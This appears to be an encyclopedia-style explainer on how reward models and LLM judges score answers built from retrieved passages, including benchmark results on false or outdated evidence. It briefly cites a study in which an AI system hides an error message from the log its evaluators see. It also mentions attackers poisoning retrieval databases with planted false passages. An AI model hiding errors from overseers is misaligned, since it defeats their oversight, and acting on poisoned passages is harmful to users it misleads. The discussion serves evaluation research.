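# Reward models as judges of retrieved evidence in retrieval-augmented generation

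## How reward models are used in retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a question along with passages from a search index or the web, and writes its answer from them. The passages can be wrong, and the model can misreport correct ones, so developers often add a second model to score the answer. A reward model learns from people's preferences, or from labels, to give better answers higher scores. An LLM judge is a language model that reads an answer and writes a verdict on it. Either one is called a verifier when it checks an answer before a system accepts it.

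Developers built the reward models used in retrieval-augmented generation mainly to compare answers. A model that does this well may still be unable to tell an accurate passage from an inaccurate one, because an answer copied carefully from a false passage looks just like one copied from a true passage.

### From question to answer

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, gives a good example of the problem in its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters asked four AI assistants news questions and graded the replies. Asked whether to worry about bird flu, Microsoft's Copilot said in part that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", and cited a BBC article from 2006.

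In one slightly simplified case, a user asks in 2025 whether a bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford. The index returns a 2006 article reporting that one is, but that trial ended long ago.

The question goes first to a retriever, the component that searches the index. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name, and their retriever shows the principle. One neural network turns each passage *z* into a list of numbers, d(*z*). Another turns the question *x* into a list q(*x*). The retriever then ranks passages by how well the two lists match:

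$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^{\top} q(x)\right)$$

Their index held 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia, and the retriever returned the best five or ten. The formula doesn't account for whether a chunk is true or when it was written. An article about a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford matches the user's question well whether it is twenty years old or a week old. Web search engines also use other signals, but in Copilot's case these did not exclude the old article.

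Next the system puts the retrieved passages (together, the retrieved context) into a prompt with the question. A typical template, from *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of LLM judges, instructs the model to use the information in the documents and not to make up an answer. The language model that writes the answer, called the generator, then produces it word by word from the question, the passages and the words it has already written. If it is given the 2006 article and answers "a vaccine trial is under way in Oxford", it is more or less following such an instruction.

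The generator also uses its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. On Natural Questions, a standard question set, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. They also showed that replacing the index updates the information the system can use. This is much of RAG's appeal, though the benefit lasts only as long as the index stays current.

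### Three kinds of scorer

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-RewardBench*, sort reward models into discriminative, generative and implicit ones.

A discriminative reward model is a language model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number, r(*x*, *y*), for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. In RAG the prompt includes the retrieved passages as well as the question. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Most training of this kind rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point. With *r_1* and *r_2* for the scores of two answers to the same prompt, its formula is

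$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer to the second. Training adjusts the reward model so that the preferences in the data become as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right)\right]$$

where *y_w* is the preferred answer, *y_l* the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores counts. If two answers score 2 and 1, the model puts the chance that a labeller prefers the first at about 73%, and it gives the same 73% for scores of 12 and 11. So a score has a meaning only beside the score of another answer to the same prompt. And "better" means whatever the labellers took it to mean. If they preferred answers that stick to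 the passages, the model learns to reward sticking to the passages, the 2006 article included.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists the drawbacks of reward models that add a layer to a language model to produce a single score. The score comes without reasons, and training the added layer can distort what the language model had learned, which makes the scores less dependable on unfamiliar data.

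Generative judges use the language model as it is and have it write its judgment. A typical prompt, from *S2J* (2025), contains a question and two answers, with instructions to write a short explanation and a final verdict of A or B in a fixed format. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria to consider together. In a RAG system, the prompt also needs to include the retrieved passages. If the system needs a numerical score, it can use the probability of the verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) defines the reward for answer A as the logarithm of the probability that the judge writes "A" as its verdict. According to Pan and colleagues, generative judges show their reasons and handle unfamiliar data better.

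Implicit reward models are a by-product. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains a generator on preference pairs without building a separate reward model first. They proved that the trained generator, or policy, nevertheless contains one:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability the trained model assigns to the answer, π_ref is the same probability under the model before this training, and β is a constant. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Without that term, an answer that training made twice as probable has an implicit reward of β log 2, and one that became less probable has a negative reward. According to Pan and colleagues, the weakness is that the reward gets entangled with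 the model's own writing habits and depends on the choice of reference model. The classification of implicit models is not settled. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts them as a branch of the discriminative family, since they too yield only a number.

### Where a scorer stands in the pipeline

A scorer can re-order or filter the passages before the generator writes anything. One of the systems that Lewis and colleagues compared with their own used such a re-ranker. Re-rankers usually score how well a passage fits the question. The 2006 article fits it well, so it belongs near the top by that measure, and only a filter that scored accuracy would remove it.

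A reward model can choose among answers after generation through best-of-N selection. The generator writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose N is eight, seven answers repeat the Oxford claim, and one includes the caveat that the article is from 2006. The user sees the answer with the caveat only if the reward model scores it above the other seven. If all eight repeat the claim, the user sees the claim regardless of the scores.

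The scores can also train the generator. In reinforcement learning the generator produces answers, receives a reward for each, and changes its weights so as to earn more. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The second term penalizes the generator for drifting from the starting model, partly because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. An error in the reward model does more damage here than in best-of-N selection because it can alter every answer the generator writes afterwards.

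The reward can come from a fixed rule instead of a learned model. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes two common rules for RAG. A citation reward measures how many of the required citations the answer contains, and a correctness reward checks whether the answer contains a known reference answer. Developers typically use a weighted sum of the two. For the bird flu question, the correctness rule works only if someone has already written the right answer for 2025. The citation rule rewards citing the 2006 article if that is the required citation. Learned reward models are meant for cases without a reference answer, and recent work applies them to narrower fields. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tests whether they favour legal answers that keep to the evidence and favour declining to answer when the evidence is too thin.

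Finally, a scorer can audit answers that users already receive. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) mentions monitoring after deployment as one of the jobs for which developers want LLM judges. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. An auditor who only compares claims with their sources would pass the Oxford claim, because its source supports it. The journalists in the EBU study graded sourcing and factual accuracy separately, and found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of 2,709 responses and with accuracy in 20%.

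### Five qualities that are easy to confuse

Relevance and sufficiency are two of the three qualities of passages that a scorer might measure. A passage is relevant if it is about what the user wants to know, as the 2006 article clearly is. The retrieved context is sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question. An article on the symptoms of bird flu would be accurate and relevant to a worried user but insufficient here, and the right response would be to abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence does not support an answer. The 2006 article looks sufficient, at least if its date was left out of the prompt, but a careful reader who saw the date would say that the article doesn't settle anything about 2025.

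Retrieved context is accurate if its relevant statements are true as of the date the question is about. The article was accurate in 2006 but is inaccurate for a question about 2025, even though its text hasn't changed.

The remaining two, faithfulness and correctness, are properties of the answer. An answer is faithful if the retrieved context supports everything it says, even if the context is wrong, and correct if what it says is true, regardless of the context. An accurate passage does not guarantee a correct answer. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the novel *1984* was published in 1949 and an answer that says Orwell wrote it that year, when he actually wrote it in 1948. Strictly, the answer is also unfaithful, because the document gives only the publication date, but a scorer that looks for matching names and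 dates could easily rate it as faithful.

To keep the two apart in the data for their own reward model, Ma and colleagues had one set of annotators mark whether each sentence of an answer agreed with the documents. A different annotator then checked the facts, with web searches and reference works to hand. Four combinations result, and the 2006 article can give rise to all of them:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
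|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "In 2006 the BBC reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford." | "A vaccine trial is under way in Oxford." |
| **Unfaithful** | "The Oxford trial ended years ago." | "The Oxford trial has just moved to a larger hospital." |

A scorer that checks faithfulness to the retrieved evidence and a scorer that checks truth reach the same verdict when an answer is both faithful and correct, or neither. A reward model's scores can therefore show which property it checks only when an answer has one without the other. When an answer is correct but unfaithful, a faithfulness scorer rejects a true statement. This loss is defensible because the user has no source to check the statement against.

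When an answer is faithful to the retrieved passage but incorrect, the scorer makes the opposite mistake and approves a false answer that carries a citation. Comparing the answer with the passage more closely will not help, since the two agree. To catch the error, the scorer needs something from outside the passage, such as the date, a second source or its own parametric knowledge. This case is therefore the main test of whether reward models can judge evidence, because a model that does well on the other three combinations of faithfulness and correctness may have learned only to compare two texts.

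Much of the field leaves the cell out by convention. Xu and colleagues note that developers typically treat the retrieved context as a gold standard. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) expects a reward model for RAG to judge faithfulness, relevance, refusal, completeness and conciseness, but does not list truth independent of the passages. The convention makes sense for a firm that wants answers from its own manual and does not want a reward model to overrule it. Parametric knowledge can also be out of date. In late May 2025, weeks after the election of Leo XIV, three of the assistants in the EBU study still named Francis as Pope. A reward model with the same outdated information would have marked down an accurate passage about Leo. But the convention depends on the index being accurate, and for an assistant that searches the open web, it assumes that the problem in the bird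 flu case won't arise.

### Reading an accuracy figure

Benchmarks usually test scorers on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where the scorer has to pick the better answer. The meaning of its accuracy depends on how it evaluates the pair. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that a discriminative reward model scores each answer independently, and the answer with the higher score wins. The order of the answers doesn't affect the result, and random scores would be right 50% of the time.

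An LLM judge usually sees both answers in one prompt, and their order matters a good deal. *Judging the Judges*, which covers 15 LLM judges and more than 150,000 evaluations, found that their tendency to favour an answer for its position is not due to chance. Xu and colleagues therefore run every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. Their metric, consistent accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the better answer both times. A judge that guesses has a one in two chance on each run, so its consistent accuracy is 25%. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, because it is right on exactly one of the two runs for every pair.

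The two scales are therefore not interchangeable. A judge that knows the better answer for 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest would have a consistent accuracy of 55% (40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60%). A reward model with the same knowledge, scoring each answer separately, would reach 70% (40% plus half of the remaining 60%).

*RewardBench 2* (2025) has a chance level of 25% because the scorer has to find the one correct answer among four. A judge that gives all four the same rating receives a quarter of a point. This rule for ties matters because LLM judges that rate answers one at a time often give several of them the same rating.

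## What a reward score can reveal about the truth of a passage

A reward model can rank answers perfectly even if its scores don't indicate whether the passages used to write them are true. This is partly because the model is trained only on comparisons between answers that share the same context, and partly because labellers often reward only faithfulness to the passages.

### Why scores from different contexts don't compare

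In RAG, the prompt in a training pair consists of a question *q* and a retrieved context *C*, and the two answers in the pair share both. Take any reward model *r* and add to its scores an amount *c* that depends on the question and the context but not on the answer:

$$r'(q, C, y) = r(q, C, y) + c(q, C)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss subtracts one answer's score from the other's, so *c* drops out:

$$r'(q, C, y_w) - r'(q, C, y_l) = r(q, C, y_w) - r(q, C, y_l)$$

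The two reward models therefore have the same loss on any set of such pairs. Rafailov and colleagues define reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent, and describe the ambiguity as a well-known problem with this family of models.

A reward model that took 100 points off every answer whose context contains a falsehood would be very good at detecting false passages. An otherwise identical model without the deduction would fit the training pairs equally well, choose the same answer in best-of-N selection, and get the same accuracy on any benchmark that compares answers to the same prompt, so this kind of training and testing does not favour the model that detects falsehoods.

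The deduction would not even affect a generator trained on the scores. Let π* be the ideal generator under the usual training objective, and *r_1* and *r_2* the scores of two answers to the same prompt. It follows from a result of Rafailov and colleagues that the probabilities of the two answers stand in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

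A deduction for false context lowers both scores by the same amount, so the ratio stays the same for every pair of answers, and so do the probabilities themselves. Put less formally, the generator loses points for passages it didn't choose and can't get them back by answering differently. (If it also decides what to search for, the passages are partly its own doing and the deduction does matter.)

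With implicit reward models, the general level of the scores is the same for a true context and a false one, if it is measured by averaging exp(*r*/β) over answers drawn from the reference model. When *r* leaves out the term that depends only on the prompt, this average is 1 for every prompt, because the trained model's probabilities add up to 1.

A trained reward model's general score level for a prompt can carry useful information, even though the training loss doesn't require it to. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six open reward models to score answers to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. It pooled all the answers and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The kept answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The paper then removed each prompt's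 general level by subtracting the average score of other answers to the same prompt. When answers were selected by these adjusted scores, their average ratings were lower for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest drops came from models trained only on pairs. The levels may be informative because a network uses the same weights for every prompt.

They were also very noisy. On a successor dataset, HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly vary from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts made up an estimated 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. A cut-off that kept 30% of answers on one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the models. A developer who discards answers below a fixed score would face the same problem. Since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured helpfulness, their results don't show whether a false passage lowers the level.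 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, advises against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

Developers can set the level in two ways. One is to train on absolute ratings, which penalizes the model for getting the level wrong. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models of two sizes with and without each prompt's average rating. With the average rating, the larger model selected answers rated 0.12 points higher, although its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%).

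The other is to compare answers across prompts. The Bradley-Terry model has long been used to rank players, who face many different opponents. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) find nothing in the theory that limits comparisons to one prompt. They prove that with enough comparisons the model recovers the true reward up to a single constant. For RAG, a training pair could set an answer based on a true passage against an answer based on a false one, and the two values of *c* would then no longer cancel. Some researchers already train reward models on pairs of contexts. But whoever labels the pair still has to know which passage is true.

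### Labels that reward only faithfulness

A reward model can still prefer a true answer to a false one within a single context. If a passage is false, and one answer repeats it while the other corrects it, the offset cancels when their scores are compared, but the difference between the answers remains. Which answer scores higher then depends on which kind of answer was preferred in the training labels.

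Many labels are deliberately designed not to measure truth. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a widely used test of faithfulness, in which a sentence *s* passes if a reader would agree that "According to P, s", where *P* is the source. Its instructions for rating summaries tell annotators to ignore whether the source article is correct or trustworthy, which they call clearly important but leave to a separate task. The verifier in *SEVA* (2026) has to decide whether a claim is attributable to a given source. In one example, the claim mentions 12 countries and the source 8, and the verifier suggests changing 12 to 8. If the source were wrong and the claim right, this change would introduce an error.

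Now take a true passage stating that the footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom, and an answer that repeats it. Replace "United Kingdom" with "United States" in both. The passage and the answer are now false, but they agree as well as before, so the faithfulness label is unchanged. If *F* is the label and the primes mark the swapped versions,

$$F(q, C, y) = F(q, C', y')$$

A perfect scorer on such data reproduces *F*, so it gives the true case and the false case the same score, and no one can tell from the score alone which case it came from. More data of the same kind or a larger model would not change this, because the scorer already makes no mistakes.

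Some datasets consist of this swap. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) automates it, replacing the names that answer a question with others of the same type to produce 99,094 samples for teaching models to prefer the context to what they learned in training. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs in which the rejected answer is true. In one, the passages describe Moore as American and say that Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, is the US president. The question is who is head of state in Moore's country. The preferred answer is Komšić and the rejected one is Charles III. A scorer that relied on real-world facts would get these pairs wrong, so training on them discourages it from doing so. The contrastive likelihood reward of *CTRL-RAG* is also meant to reward faithfulness to the context. *Context Filtering with Reward Modeling in Question Answering*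 (Kim and Thorne, 2024) favors summaries of a passage that are likely to contain the expected answer, which also does not check whether the passage is true.

Labellers who care about truth solve the problem only if they can find out what is true. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did, such as a log from which the system has hidden an error message. These evaluators judge what they see by its average value over all the situations they think possible. Suppose an annotator believes that 80% of passages like the one on screen are true, and values a faithful answer at 1 if the passage is true and −1 if it is false. The annotator will then value the answer at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 whether or not the passage is true. Lang and colleagues prove that such feedback can leave part of the true reward undetermined even when the evaluators'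 beliefs are known exactly, though in some settings the ambiguity vanishes.

Labels can reflect whether claims are true if they are designed to. Ma and colleagues did this by giving their fact-checker a web search. In Jin and colleagues' benchmark, the labels for general helpfulness favour answers that are faithful to the documents, but a separate set of questions includes false documents written by GPT-4o, and its labels favour answers that aren't misled by them. Training a reward model on both kinds of label would encourage it to distinguish true passages from false ones, but it would still need information that lets it do so.

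### Where information about truth can come from

The swap works because it changes the passage and the answer together. To detect it, a scorer needs information that the swap did not change. The four main candidates are parametric knowledge, other passages, the source and date of the passage, and the results of a further search.

Parametric knowledge can be surprisingly strong. When Bi and colleagues gave GPT-4o questions with a false passage, it gave the true answer 56.7% of the time and the passage's answer only 12.1% of the time. They chose facts from popular Wikipedia entries so that models would remember them well, and we should expect much weaker knowledge of a company's internal rules or last week's news. Parametric knowledge also goes out of date. For example, some assistants still named Francis as Pope when he no longer was.

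A generator's knowledge can affect even a score that measures only faithfulness. If the generator tends to depart from passages it has reason to doubt, a low faithfulness score is a weak sign that the passage is wrong. But training generators to be faithful removes that sign. After Bi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way, it gave the false passage's answer 92.3% of the time, up from 61.5%.

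If four passages say that a trial has ended and one says that it is under way, the one that disagrees is suspect. Comparing passages this way requires no prior knowledge of the topic, so it is attractive for recent or obscure questions. It fails when the passages share an origin. If five news sites rewrote the same mistaken agency report, all five are wrong. Older articles can also outnumber a newer one that corrects them. Jin and colleagues point out that attackers can poison the databases that RAG systems search. An attacker who can plant one false passage can probably plant several.

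The source and date would have been enough to catch the error in the bird flu case. Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution attaches a time to every claim, and a claim that a trial is under way in 2025 does not pass their test against an article from 2006. A strict faithfulness scorer could therefore catch the error without any knowledge of vaccines, provided that its input includes both dates. Often it doesn't, because systems split documents into chunks and the date may be in another chunk or a separate field. Websites also put new dates on old text. A good source is right more often than a bad one, but not always, so its name can't show whether a particular claim is true.

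Finally, the scorer can look for more evidence. The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) retrieves documents for each answer and has a verifier check whether they contradict it. The answer gets a reward of either 1 or 0. This can expose a false passage if the search finds a better one. But the paper defines correctness as consistency with reliable sources, so something still has to establish that the new sources are reliable. A second search of the same index may well return the same article. Since the verifier looks only for contradictions, a false claim that none of the retrieved documents mentions would presumably pass.

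### Weighing a passage against a judge's knowledge

Even a judge with good information can weigh it badly. Suppose a question has two possible answers: A, that the Oxford trial is over, and B, that it is still under way. From its parametric knowledge alone, before reading anything, a judge gives A a probability of 0.7. It then reads a passage that says B. Let *r* now stand for the passage's reliability, meaning the chance that a passage of this kind gives the right answer. If A is true, the passage says B only by mistake, with probability 1 − *r*. If B is true, it says B with probability *r*. Bayes' rule gives

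$$P(A \mid \text{passage says } B) = \frac{0.7\,(1 - r)}{0.7\,(1 - r) + 0.3\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.9, the probability of A is 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21, and the judge should no longer favour A. With *r* = 0.6, it is 0.28/0.46, or about 0.61, and the judge should still favour A. The judge should follow the passage only if the passage's reliability exceeds 0.7, the judge's own confidence in A.

A pure faithfulness scorer behaves as if *r* were 1, which takes A to zero whatever the judge knew before. A judge that ignores the passage behaves as if *r* were 0.5, so A stays at 0.7. A user may want either behavior. *When Context Misleads* (2026) notes that simply discounting the retrieved context makes answers more accurate for users who want the truth, but worse for those who asked the model to stick to the documents. Its method uses the user's request to decide whether to favor the documents or the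 model's own knowledge.

If three independent passages support B, each 60% reliable, their probabilities multiply, so 0.6 becomes 0.6³ = 0.216, 0.4 becomes 0.4³ = 0.064, and the probability of A falls to about 0.41. If two of the passages are copies of the third, they add no evidence, and the probability of A should stay at 0.61. A judge that mistakes the copies for independent reports therefore wrongly switches to B because of a single weak source.

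| What the judge reads | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 |
| One passage for B, 90% reliable | 0.21 |
| One passage for B, 60% reliable | 0.61 |
| Three for B, 60% reliable, independent | 0.41 |
| Three for B, 60% reliable, copies of one report | 0.61 |
| The same three, with a 50% chance that they are copies | 0.57 |

The last row suggests that a judge doesn't have to trace where every passage came from, because a 50% chance of copying is enough to keep A ahead.

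If a reward model scores A 0.85 points above B, the Bradley-Terry formula also gives about 0.70, but this is the chance that a labeller prefers A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that such scores are not probabilities of being correct, and that uses that need real probabilities require a separate calibration step. If A is really true in only 60% of the cases where the judge gives 0.7, one contrary passage with a reliability of 60% is enough to bring A down to 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the judge and the passage are independent. If the judge learned its answer from the same article in training, the calculation counts that article twice.

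### What a judge may do anyway

These arguments concern what the training data require of a scorer, but a trained scorer can do more. A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large part of the web, and training on a few thousand preference pairs is unlikely to erase what it learned. It may well give a lower score to a claim it can identify as false, even though no label rewarded it for doing so.

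Ordinary training data make it hard to predict whether a reward model will score an answer for its faithfulness to the passage or for its truth. If nearly all the passages in a dataset are accurate, a faithful answer is usually also true. One reward model might therefore learn to compare texts, another to recall facts, and a third to do some of both, all with the same accuracy on the training pairs. To find out which a model does, researchers have to give it false passages and see which answer it scores higher.

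## Benchmarks that ask reward models to choose between two answers

RAG-RewardBench, by Jin and colleagues, contains 184 pairs of answers to questions whose retrieved context mixes true and false passages. One answer in each pair gives the true fact, and the other repeats the falsehood. In late 2024 the best of 45 scorers picked the true answer 85% of the time, while several small ones did about as well as chance. ContextualJudgeBench by Xu and colleagues, the other large benchmark for RAG judges, assumes every passage is true. It mostly measures how well judges compare answers with their sources and whether they can recognise a justified refusal. Common reward models do far worse than chance at recognising justified refusals.

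### Who labelled the pairs

The conflict pairs belong to a set of 1,485. Jin and colleagues built it by drawing questions from 18 datasets, fetching passages with five open-source retrievers and Google Search, and collecting answers from 24 generators. The generators ranged from open models with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Subset | Pairs | What the better answer does |
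|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 262 | Answers the question usefully and follows the documents |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 306 | Combines facts from several documents without logical errors |
| Citation | 361 | Cites the right text, and no more than it needs |
| Harmlessness | 155 | Avoids leaking private data or passing on harmful content |
| Abstention | 217 | Declines when the documents don't contain the answer |
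| Conflict | 184 | Gives the true fact although some documents contradict it |

Because the prompts are long, Jin and colleagues used four commercial models to label the answers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model rated the answers on criteria such as correctness and faithfulness. The researchers dropped prompts on which the ratings disagreed too much, averaged the rest, and paired answers whose averages differed by 1 to 2 points. They also found that pairs with a wider gap are easier to judge, so the overall scores on the benchmark depend partly on the gap they chose.

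To check the labels, a graduate-level annotator judged 50 pairs from each subset. The annotator's judgments had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' labels, with 0.83 for conflict and 0.74 for multi-hop reasoning. If these figures compare binary choices, and the better answer comes first about half the time, a correlation of 0.83 means agreement on about 92% of pairs. Even a scorer that always agreed with the annotator would then score only about 92% on the conflict subset.

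The four labelling models were also among the 45 scorers. As scorers, they saw both answers and had to name the better one without giving reasons. GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 69.2% of all pairs, Gemini 1.5 Flash on 64.4%, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 60.5% and GPT-4o-mini on 59.5%. Individually, then, the models did not reproduce their joint labels very well. Averaging four ratings removes some noise, and rating answers on detailed criteria is a different task from making a quick choice between two. A low score on this benchmark may depend as much on how the researchers put the question as on the scorer's ability.

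### Choosing between a true and a false passage

For the conflict subset, GPT-4o wrote false documents to go with real ones on questions from three factual question sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. In one example, the question is which mountain is the highest in Great Britain. At least two passages name Ben Nevis, and four name "Mount Glencoe", which does not exist. The preferred answer, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gives Ben Nevis and points out that the other four references are wrong. The rejected answer, by Llama 3.1 8B, gives Mount Glencoe, then adds that one reference has Ben Nevis as the tallest.

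The table shows some of the results from late 2024, in percent. Jin and colleagues ran LLM judges with the two answers in both orders and averaged the two accuracies, so random guessing gives 50% for every kind of scorer.

| Scorer | Kind | All pairs | Helpfulness | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Generative | 78.3 | 85.9 | 83.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B v0.2 | Discriminative | 74.5 | 80.9 | 67.9 |
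| Nemotron-70B-Reward | Discriminative | 70.8 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 69.2 | 75.2 | 72.3 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Discriminative | 67.6 | 77.5 | 54.3 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Discriminative | 63.8 | 66.4 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 59.5 | 70.8 | 57.6 |
| Tülu-3-8B | Implicit | 55.1 | 66.8 | 42.4 |

With only 184 pairs, small differences in score mean little. Nemotron leads Skywork-Critic by three pairs, and any score between about 43% and 57% is consistent with guessing.

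The overall score is a poor guide to the conflict score because it weights the subsets by their number of pairs, and conflict pairs make up only an eighth of the total. Nemotron has the best conflict score but ranks eighth overall, while the third-ranked model picks the true answer in only about two thirds of the conflict pairs. A developer who chose a reward model by its overall rank could easily end up with one that handles false passages poorly.

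The models' factual knowledge probably explains much of the difference in their conflict scores. Among the InternLM2 reward models, the score rises with size, from 41.3% at 1.8 billion parameters to 51.1% at 7 billion and 54.3% at 20 billion, and larger models generally remember more facts. Several of the largest models did better on conflict than on ordinary helpfulness, which would make sense if they already knew the answers. Size isn't the only factor, though, since Skywork-Critic-8B reached 78.8%, well ahead of GPT-4o.

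Scorers can improve a great deal when given facts they lack. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities without writing any text, on JudgeBench, a general test of whether judges can identify correct answers. Eleven of them scored 69% to 85% without a reference answer, and 90% to 93% when GPT-5.6 wrote one for each question and they only had to check agreement with it. A small model that fails on the Ben Nevis pair may therefore be able to compare answers but lack the facts about the mountain. In a RAG system, however, the retrieved passages are supposed to supply the missing facts, and here some of them are false.

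A scorer can also pick the right answer without weighing the evidence. In the Ben Nevis example, a scorer that never read the passages might well choose correctly, because the preferred answer comes from a much stronger generator and discusses the disagreement openly, while the rejected answer contradicts itself. The false documents may also be recognisable by their style. One reads like a social media post about a climb with "absolutely stunning" views, whereas several of the real passages are dry chunks of encyclopedia text. An obvious control is to remove the passages and measure how far each scorer's accuracy falls.

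GPT-4o invented the falsehoods to contradict facts that many models have memorised. By contrast, an outdated article, such as the 2006 report of a vaccine trial in Oxford, was true when written, comes from a respectable source and may have no competing passage beside it. A reward model's success with the Mount Glencoe example is therefore weak evidence that it can handle outdated articles.

Jin and colleagues also used nine generators trained specifically for RAG as implicit reward models, comparing the probabilities that each assigned to the two answers. On the conflict pairs, all nine scored between 41.8% and 47.8%, where guessing would average 50%. Most of the individual scores are compatible with guessing, and the nine results aren't independent because some of the generators share a base model. But they provide no evidence that learning to use retrieved passages teaches a model to prefer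 the true ones.

A perfect score on this subset would show that a scorer prefers the true answer within a given context, but not that its scores drop when the context is false. Jin and colleagues found that scores on the multi-hop subset correlate with gains in best-of-N selection, but they checked this on multi-hop questions, not conflicting passages.

### A benchmark that takes the context as true

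ContextualJudgeBench has 2,000 pairs of answers, which judges should compare using four criteria in a fixed order. If only one answer is a refusal, the correct choice depends on whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. If neither is a refusal, the judge should choose the more faithful answer, then the more complete one if they are equally faithful, and then the more concise one if they are also equally complete.

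Xu and colleagues divided the pairs into eight splits of roughly 250. Two splits test refusals, one with answerable questions and one with unanswerable ones. The other six test faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, each once for question answering and once for summaries. Some pairs come from existing human annotations. For others, a language model wrote or altered one of the answers, for example by leaving out important details.

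The best judge in 2025 was OpenAI's o1, with a consistent accuracy of 55.3%. It was followed by o3-mini at 52.6%, DeepSeek-R1 at 51.9% and SFRJudge-70B, a model fine-tuned for judging, at 51.4%. Guessing gives 25% on this measure. o1's average hides large differences:

| Split | o1, consistent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | 96.0 |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 48.4 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4 |
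| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2 |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4 |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7 |
| Conciseness, questions | 15.3 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0 |

The conciseness results are low partly because judges tend to prefer longer answers, and here the better answer is usually the shorter one.

None of these figures measures whether a judge detects a false passage. Xu and colleagues instruct the judges to choose the answer "more faithful to the context", and the labels follow the same rule. In one pair, the question is whether Star Wars was a book or a movie first. According to the context, the novelization of the 1977 film came out in November 1976, so "the book" is the better answer. If the context gave the publication date as 1978, "the movie" would be better. A judge that compared texts well would get both versions right without knowing anything about Star Wars.

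For some of the pairs, Xu and colleagues produced the unfaithful answer by prompting a model to write one that "can be a correct answer to the question" but doesn't fit the context. When the model succeeded, the benchmark counts a true answer as the wrong choice, so a judge that favors true answers may lose points.

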